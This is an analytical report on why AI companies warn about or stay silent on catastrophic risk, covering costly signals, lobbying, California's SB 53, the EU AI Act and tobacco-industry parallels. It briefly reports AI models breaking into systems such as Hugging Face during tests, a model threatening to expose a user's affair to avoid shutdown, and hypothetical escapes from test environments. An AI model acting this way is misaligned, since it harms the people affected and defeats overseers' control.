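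In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour used the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour argued that the danger becomes the reason for building the technology, on the reasoning that if somebody is going to create a machine that could end humanity, conscientious people had better do it first. He also objected that researchers call regular patterns in a model's output "goals" and then treat these goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as survival.

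One claim is that Anthropic's warnings make it look responsible. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the company's work on defence, cybersecurity and public policy as part of a strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Anthropic introduced models for national security customers in June 2025 and won a US Department of Defense contract the next month. According to the analysis, Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses helped it gain a reputation for responsibility.

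*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argued that talk of future catastrophe both makes present harms seem small and suggests that only the companies building AI can control it. Kayser-Bril wrote the article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making. He noted that the nuclear industry, which has more experience of catastrophic risk than most, always played that risk down. He was mainly concerned about the effect on regulation.

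### Evidence against the advertising claim

Most of the largest technology companies have played down the dangers of AI, which they would be unlikely to do if warnings helped sell it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with human-level abilities. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 and still thought in 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. Amazon's 2024 letter to shareholders praised generative AI without mentioning extinction. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

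Huang's case is the hardest for the critics to explain. A phone company may gain little from the idea that AI is all-powerful, but Nvidia profits from almost every dollar that developers spend on training. If fear of AI attracted investment, Huang would have had more reason than almost anyone to spread it.

Altman also became more reassuring as OpenAI gained more products to sell. In late 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. The critics can reply that both Altman and Amodei issued much louder warnings in 2026, when their companies were preparing to sell shares. But other events that year, including the break-ins by their own models, may also have prompted those warnings.

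Serazio's study of more than 70 television commercials for AI offers further evidence. He found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs, and the commercials showed people using AI to organise book clubs and write eulogies. AI companies apparently do not choose to talk about catastrophic risk when they pay for advertising and can say whatever they think will sell.

Frightening the public also has drawbacks for AI developers. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* observed that AI founders now seem baffled when people take their warnings seriously. In April 2026, after a firebombing and what Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* called escalating political violence over AI, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Platformer noted that AI was becoming less popular as it spread. A company may still gain from warnings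 if they impress business customers and investors while alarming the public.

Evidence that the warnings are sincere does not settle the argument. Seymour's Jacobin essay accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Even Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, liked Coxon's posts because they "cast light" on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. But a sincere warning can raise sales by accident, and if the critics are describing only that effect, they have not explained why a company chooses to speak.

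The advertising claim is easier to test by asking whether a particular warning flatters the product. Amodei's prediction that a swarm of agents might take over the internet makes AI look formidable, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence makes the company look unprepared. If companies used warnings mainly as advertising, they would talk about how powerful their models are and not about how little they understand them. Their leaders talk about both, although Anthropic's official reply to Coxon left out the second. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether companies benefit from attention to existential risk among the field's basic disagreements, and nobody has measured the effect of warnings on sales.

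### Costly signals

If companies can easily issue warnings they don't believe, outsiders need another way to judge which warnings are sincere. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, pointed out that many economists expect people to disbelieve a manager's announcement unless a costly signal accompanies it. A costly signal is an act or statement that people believe because a company of another kind would not find it worthwhile. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that his 1973 theory shows why someone might study for a degree in a field they will never work in. The degree proves to employers that they were able to finish it.

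Delaying a release signals concern about a model only if a developer that considers its model safe would lose money by delaying. Suppose that a three-month delay loses a developer $600 million in sales but improves its reputation by $200 million. A developer that considers the model safe would lose $400 million overall, so it releases the model on time. A developer that expects an early release to cause $1 billion in damage to its business would gain $600 million by waiting. Outsiders who see the delay can infer that the developer is worried. They cannot infer this from a press release about danger, because either developer could issue one for free.

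The inference fails if the reputation is worth more than the lost sales. This problem is serious when a company is about to sell shares. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so a reputation for responsibility that raised its value by 0.1% would be worth $1.5 billion, enough to cover the cost of the delay in the example twice. Even a developer with no safety worries might then delay a model for the sake of its reputation.

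In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI. It defined costly signals slightly differently, as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word, and described four kinds.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Promising to test models before release |
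| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, after making the commitment | Continuing to let others verify its systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover the money | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

The brief's example of installment costs was Anthropic's decision to delay its first Claude model until another company had released a similar product. Anthropic gave up sales every week it waited.

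In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities, according to *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a University of Maryland research centre. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales, which makes the warning more believable than one made only in an essay. Calling the model too dangerous to sell was also very good publicity, but the more sales a company gives up, the less plausible it is that publicity was its only reason.

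Outsiders can also infer less from such decisions as they become common. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) points to a TIME article about developers restricting access to their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind and Mythos. Once customers expect every developer to restrict its best model, a developer may do so just to avoid looking careless.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it implies. By this standard, the one-sentence statement of 2023 is easy to fake, because signing it committed nobody to anything. Altman's and Amodei's vague promises at the Security Council to slow down are only slightly harder to fake. OpenAI's pause over Astra in August is harder still, because it delayed work on a product. Anthropic's promise in September to take the first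 step of its plan whatever its rivals did is a commitment that outsiders can check. But companies can rewrite their own policies, as Anthropic did in February.

A stronger signal would remove the company's choice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States might reassure its adversaries, uses the term "foreclosure guarantees" for measures that would make it difficult or impossible for a country to do what others fear. An AI developer could come close by giving an outside body the legal power to block a release. METR's access to Anthropic lets it find problems but not stop a release.

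Individuals can send costly signals too. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Kokotajlo put his OpenAI equity at risk. Someone who did not believe in the danger would have had little reason to do either. These signals are good evidence of what the two believed, but their employers did not bear the cost.

### Comparisons with rivals

Competition should lead developers to warn publicly about dangers they all share but stay silent about how their own models compare with a rival's. If a chief executive says that AI could end humanity, customers have no reason to switch to another company, because the warning applies equally to rivals' models. But if the executive says that the company's model is twice as likely as a rival's to help someone make a pathogen, customers have a strong reason to switch.

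Fear of lawsuits and investors would also make a company vague about its own models, but the competition explanation more specifically predicts that admitting a fault should be less damaging once a rival has admitted the same one. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their models' hacks only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure had also made it harder for the others to claim ignorance, since anyone could now ask whether they had checked their own models. The sequence fits the theory, although legal duties and the chance of a leak could have produced it too. OpenAI's reply to California's lawsuit also described the fault as one shared by the whole industry.

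Even the safest developer has reasons not to publish a comparison with its rivals. Grossman's reasoning implies that it should, and that the second safest should then publish one to distinguish itself from the third. But developers have no agreed tests for catastrophic risks, so a rival can dispute the method or publish a different test that it wins. The leader may also fall behind with its next model. And a company that says its model helps would-be poisoners less often than a competitor's is also admitting to customers that the model sometimes helps poisoners.

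Companies can avoid these problems by making comparisons that nobody can check. When Amodei claimed at the Security Council that Anthropic had the best safety record in the industry, he did not say which rival's model had failed which test. Competition would explain this boast, but hypocrisy avoidance does not.

Developers have made at least one exception. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, and both published what they found, including faults in their own models. The models were already on sale, so neither company risked delaying a launch, and neither had to admit its faults alone.

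## Regulatory strategy as an explanation

Governments can license, buy or ban AI models and fine the companies that make them, so developers have good reason to consider how officials will react to what they say. There are three accounts of how this could lead to silence. In one, companies warn about AI in general to gain influence over future rules, but avoid specifics that would justify strict ones. In another, they keep quiet because they fear a government that dislikes such warnings. In the third, the law itself changes what companies say, by requiring some statements and making others risky.

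### Warning in general to influence the rules

A company that warns about a danger early is likely to be among the first that legislators consult about it, but it has less reason to give details. A test showing that a particular model can help someone make a pathogen is an argument for blocking that model, while a general warning that AI could be dangerous is compatible with almost any law, including a weak one.

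In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked first for laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, which could later justify more precise rules. If he is right, legislators need detailed evidence to justify strict regulation and developers hold much of it, so a developer that opposes such regulation can delay it by saying little.

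Officials may also have trouble believing precise claims from a company that wants milder rules than they do. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this problem in 1982. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows where. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, the developer wants them milder by 0.1, and nobody can check what the developer says. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger by 0.1, so the regulator can't trust them.

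A cruder message can be. Let the developer say either "serious" or "not serious", with the dividing line at *a*. The regulator responds to each message with the average danger it implies, which is *a*/2 for "not serious" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "serious". The developer has no reason to lie if, exactly at the line, it dislikes the two responses equally. The strictness it wants there, *a* − 0.1, must therefore be halfway between them:

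*a* − 0.1 = (1 + 2*a*) ÷ 4

This gives *a* = 0.7, so the regulator sets the strictness at either 0.35 or 0.85. When the developer wants rules 0.1 milder than the regulator does, it can credibly use at most two categories. It could use five if it wanted rules only 0.02 milder, and it could convey nothing if it wanted them at least 0.25 milder.

In this model, companies that partly disagree with their regulators give vague warnings, and companies closer to the regulator's view can be more precise. But the model only covers claims that regulators cannot check, such as a probability of extinction, so it does not explain silence about a break-in that investigators could confirm.

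### Altman on government approval

In May 2023, Altman asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable models. At another Senate hearing two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe towards a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's wording invited agreement, but the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023 is also a form of prior approval. By September 2026, Altman had changed his position again. ABC News reported that he and Amodei were both calling for independent testing of the most powerful models before release.

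Altman may simply have changed his mind twice. His views also followed the politics of the time. By the 2025 hearing, President Donald Trump had revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight, and Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House to announce a huge data centre project. The 2026 shift is harder to explain by politics, because Trump still opposed strict regulation.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is separate evidence. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed EU officials to soften the AI Act, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper for those officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI could have believed this, since GPT-3 was a weak model and Altman was asking for rules on much stronger ones. Still, the company's private message to officials was more reassuring than its public one.

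### Lobbying on state bills

American states have done most of the legislating on catastrophic AI risk, and their bills show which rules developers will accept when a vote is near.

| Bill | Main provisions | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety plans and audits, with liability for catastrophic harm | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
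| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Expressed support when the governor signed it | Supported it |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Limits on developers' liability | Backed it | Backed a competing bill |

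Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, noted that Anthropic had publicly opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53, and suggested that the company supports the kind of regulation it prefers. This is a fair description of Anthropic's first position. In July 2024, the company objected, among other things, to letting the state penalize a developer before any harm had happened. But after legislators amended the bill, Amodei told the governor that it was probably worth having.

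In New York, technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and legislators negotiated amendments that removed this ban, the provision closest to a stopping condition, and made the text much more like California's. OpenAI supported the bill only after Hochul had secured the changes.

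In September 2026, Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the act, made the most direct accusation of double-dealing. He wrote that technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists and trade associations to do "the very opposite". According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. That month, OpenAI representatives told reporters that developers needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate them.

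OpenAI could reconcile the two positions by saying that it wants one national system rather than different audits in every state, but it did not say this in the reply that Axios reported. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's Dean Ball said his "preferred policy is to have one", and that the lack of one was a big issue and not unique to OpenAI. His admission about incident reports was frank but did not address the lobbying, which Axios may not have asked him about.

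Bores is not neutral, because Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made his campaign for Congress its first target. His charge is also hard to check in general, because federal lobbying disclosures list a company's spending and the bills it lobbied on but not what it asked for. Companies can also stay silent on a bill, or even praise it, while their trade association opposes it.

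### Companies that asked for binding rules

Amodei's proposal of June 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers avoided specifics in order to avoid strict rules. He wanted a law requiring qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei compared this to aircraft regulation, and wrote that stricter measures might become necessary if AI systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

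His September plan went further. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) described its three parts. Developers would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, with desks, badges and company laptops. The US government could exempt developers from competition law so they could agree on safety standards. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to do the first part on its own, and Altman quickly committed OpenAI to it too. At the Security Council, both men asked for shared testing standards and warned that AI could concentrate power, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026).

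Sceptics can reply that a company may want strict rules if they hurt its competitors more than they hurt it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposal would bring accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. A test that costs $20 million takes 0.04% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, but 10% if it is $200 million. However, Amodei's computing threshold would exempt most small companies, so the burden would be heaviest for challengers just large enough to cross it.

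Trump raised the opposite objection. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Boak, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). He was criticizing the executives' business sense, but if the rules really would ruin their companies, asking for them is strong evidence of sincerity. Leading companies have also asked for rules they could tolerate. In 2019, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet regulation on privacy, elections and harmful content.

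Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that AI companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, as ABC News reported. Amodei's proposal serves that purpose, since it would limit the government's blocking power to four risks and protect companies against political favouritism. The evidence is therefore consistent with Anthropic wanting influence over the rules, but much less so with it hiding specifics to avoid them. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Amodei argued against the ban in *The New York Times* by describing a test in which an Anthropic model had threatened to expose a user's affair to avoid being shut down.

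The theory fits OpenAI better, at least until 2026. OpenAI had been less specific in public than Anthropic and more hostile to binding rules, but other differences between the two companies could have caused both tendencies.

### The Trump administration's hostility to warnings

Companies that fear government would say less when officials punish or ridicule warnings, as US officials have done since 2025. On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

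Other officials and allies had already taken the same side. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed a pause on the more conventional ground that China would not pause.

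These attacks had little visible effect on their targets. Nine days after Trump's posts, Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that AI could endanger humanity, and Amodei published the second part of his essay in November. On the day of the posts, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep people in control of AI, Boak reported. A person familiar with the matter told Boak that Altman and Trump had met the previous week, so a loss of access to the president does not explain why Altman spoke out.

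The timing of earlier silence does not fit this explanation well either. Altman left extinction out of his essay "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and his administration was negotiating safety commitments with developers. Zuckerberg and LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover long before Trump called them a hoax. Trump's return may have encouraged Altman's milder tone in 2025 but cannot have started it.

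Developers' leaders give sweeping warnings, such as those about human extinction, more freely than specific ones. This is also the opposite of what we would expect if companies were keeping quiet because the government ridicules stories about the end of the world. They would then drop the warnings about extinction and keep those about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which Washington already treats as security problems.

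A developer that expects officials to act on what it discloses, for example by banning a model, has a reason to say less about what its next model can do. The government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models in 2026. Yet Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins that July, only weeks after the ban.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon was mainly about military use of its models, though it is often cited as punishment for the company's views on safety. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to let the government use its technology for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", marking it as a danger to national security.

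Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute would probably have happened even if nobody at Anthropic had ever mentioned extinction. A contractor that restricts how the military can use its product creates a practical problem for the Pentagon, whatever the contractor thinks about superintelligence. But if the district court is right about retaliation, the government also punished Anthropic for what it said. Other developers could reasonably conclude that openly disagreeing with the administration is dangerous on any subject, including catastrophic risk. The appeals court's decision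 increases that danger, because it suggests that a company may have to remain under such a designation even if it believes the motive was unlawful.

The other companies' conduct since then only weakly supports this. OpenAI became more outspoken about catastrophic risk after February, as did Anthropic itself. Google's leaders said less, but they were already quieter before the dispute began.

### The S-1 on political backlash

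In its October S-1, Anthropic told investors that its public positions, policy advocacy and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from influential political figures. It also wrote that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026) collected the main passages about this risk in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

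The company listed several forms this might take. Officials could investigate it, apply rules to it but not to similar competitors, or treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff. It also mentioned an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, and the possible return of export controls on its models. It did not name Trump, who in September had sarcastically called Amodei a "perfect little angel".

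Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court. According to Nolan, it also said customers might put off or give up buying its products, or demand extra contractual protection. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that companies, especially government contractors, often warn investors about risks from government. But few tell shareholders, as Anthropic did, that their own chief executive's opinions may bring investigations.

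This is good evidence for the premise that speaking about AI safety can be expensive, but it does little to show that the expense keeps Anthropic quiet. According to Stanciuc, the company told the same investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to keep doing so. The effect may be greater on companies that have never spoken out, but this is hard to check because outsiders can't see the statements those companies decided not to make.

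### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is the one that applies to whistleblowers' reports: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident to which a developer's model contributes. The harm must happen in one of these ways:

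- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm that builds up slowly through many events, such as a gradual concentration of power. But it includes loss of control, which most of the companies in Saeri and colleagues' count never mentioned.

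Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it handles safety incidents. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that one evades oversight. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

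SB 53 requires large developers to discuss mechanisms, their own models and their plans. It does not require them to state a probability of catastrophe. They must describe thresholds for identifying dangerous abilities but need not promise to stop development when a model crosses one.

Some of the information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and it happened during a test.

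Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. The ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

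Suppose a model escapes its test environment in two tests out of ten. Its developer could say that its models always stay under control, that this one escaped twice, or that it tests its models carefully. The ban makes the false reassurance illegal, so the developer must choose between the accurate statement and the vague one. If it is releasing the model, the law also requires it to publish the results of its assessments, which gives it a reason to be accurate. But if an executive gives an interview about an unreleased model, the vague answer is legal and safer than the accurate one.

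The ban could also discourage frank guesses, much as securities law does. The good-faith exemption may protect an executive who gives a 10% chance of disaster from the company's next model, but a prosecutor could still ask for any colleague's higher estimate. The ban covers only risk from a company's own models, so it gives developers a small additional reason to warn about AI as a whole instead of about their own models. The ban also covers exaggeration, so a company that invented a danger to advertise a model would be breaking the law.

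Frameworks create a similar problem, because SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own framework. The attorney general can enforce a precise promise but can do little with a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said its framework's wording was ambiguous.

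Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month, weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests that the company may have been worried about enforcement, but there is good reason to doubt this, because Anthropic had already published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It also argued that pausing alone would achieve little, which would have been a reason to change the policy even without a new law.

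SB 53 cannot explain developers' silence before 2026, whatever its effect on their statements now. Altman changed the subject in the Senate more than two years before the law existed.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will take effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements are much like California's, and it has a similar rule against false statements. Developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

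The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so.

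| Law | In force in December 2026 | Who receives the information | False or missing information | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | The public and the state | Bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mainly the Commission | Penalizes incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
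| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | The public and the state | Bans false statements | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

European law is tougher on silence than California's, because an incomplete answer to the Commission can be an offence. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion for leaving something out, far more than the maximum penalty for a single false statement in California. But officials must keep business secrets confidential, so a company can comply with the AI Act while telling the public very little.

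A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers who follow it assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 lists almost the same four risks, so the European list may be influencing what companies say elsewhere, although DeepSeek could have drawn on Chinese standards.

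From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents that developers report to it. The summary will give outsiders a little more to compare with companies' public statements, but it will be anonymous, so they won't know which company reported what.

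## Tobacco and fossil fuel companies compared

Outsiders mostly have to rely on staff who choose to speak to learn what AI developers think in private. Historians of the tobacco and oil industries can compare internal documents with what the companies told the public. The documents show that cigarette makers and ExxonMobil manufactured doubt by publicly disputing evidence their own experts accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic have not done this about catastrophic risk in general, since their leaders say the risk is real. The comparison works better for narrower questions, such as how much a company reveals about its own products.

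### What cigarette makers knew and said

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Researchers had just produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar, and the government might respond by restricting smoking. According to Kayser-Bril, the executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly.

On January 4, 1954, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations published *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated audience of 43 million Americans. They wrote that the mouse experiments were not conclusive, that experts disagreed about what causes lung cancer, and that there was "no proof" smoking was one of the causes. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to pay for research and announced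 a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a respected scientist in charge and advisers who had no stake in the industry.

Some of the sponsors may have meant this in 1954, when scientists were still arguing about the evidence. But Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had concluded in 1953 that published research tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three British tobacco scientists toured American companies and laboratories and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking causes the disease. In January 1964, the US Surgeon General published the findings of a committee that had worked for 14 months. Its main conclusion, quoted in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, was that smoking is "causally related to lung cancer in men". The companies continued to dispute this for decades.

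The gap between private and public statements is even clearer for nicotine. In 1963, Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

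The tobacco industry's most famous document is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1969, a Brown & Williamson employee wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* says the memo proposed adding defensive text to cigarette advertisements and was probably written by a brand marketing supervisor. One of the project's goals was to remove the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. If the marketing staff thought the conviction was false, they were not disputing evidence they privately accepted. The memo proves that the company set out to create a controversy, but documents such as Yeaman's are needed to show that it privately accepted the evidence.

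In a 1972 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal*, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote that the industry had defended itself for nearly 20 years in litigation, politics and public opinion by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". This strategy helps a company that expects lawsuits, because a statement that more research is needed is much harder to disprove than a denial.

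### Lawyers' control over research

Tobacco companies also practiced deliberate ignorance, meaning they tried to avoid learning things that could hurt them. A scientist chooses a study because it might answer an important question, but a lawyer defending a cigarette maker has a reason to avoid the same study, because a plaintiff could later demand the result.

*The Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of articles about Brown & Williamson's internal papers in July 1995. One of them, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, examined how lawyers helped choose the outside research the industry funded, and how the industry used the results to influence public policy. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later ruled against the industry, wrote that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" in the deception (quoted in Discover's *Seven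 Days to Go*). She found that they had told scientists which research they should and should not do, arranged for documents to be destroyed, and made baseless claims that documents were confidential legal advice.

Victor DeNoble, a researcher at Philip Morris, found in the early 1980s that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a sign that it was addictive. The company concealed this result by making him withdraw a paper about it, and avoided further results by closing his laboratory in 1984.

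### How the tobacco documents came out

The first large set of documents came from leaks. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced the journal's series, lists as their sources an anonymous source, Congress and the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company. Lawsuits by American states then produced far more. Settlements in 1998 required the companies to make their documents public, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of them.

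The federal government sued the main cigarette makers in September 1999. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* recounts that Judge Kessler dismissed the government's claims for past medical spending but let it argue that the companies had broken racketeering law, which covers organized patterns of crime such as fraud. The trial, held without a jury, began in 2004. The Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth* reports that Kessler heard 84 witnesses and took a year to write a 1,652-page opinion, which she issued in August 2006.

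Her findings are unusual because they cover motive, which is normally the hardest part of strategic silence to prove. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) reproduces the main finding, that over about 50 years different companies at different times had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. They did so to maintain their public positions, protect themselves from health claims in court and avoid regulation. Fear of liability and fear of regulation are also two of the explanations offered for AI developers' silence, and the tobacco case shows that both can keep an industry from telling the truth for decades.

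An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in May 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The companies had argued that their right to free speech protected them. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, the appeals court ruled that this right does not extend to deliberately false or misleading statements.

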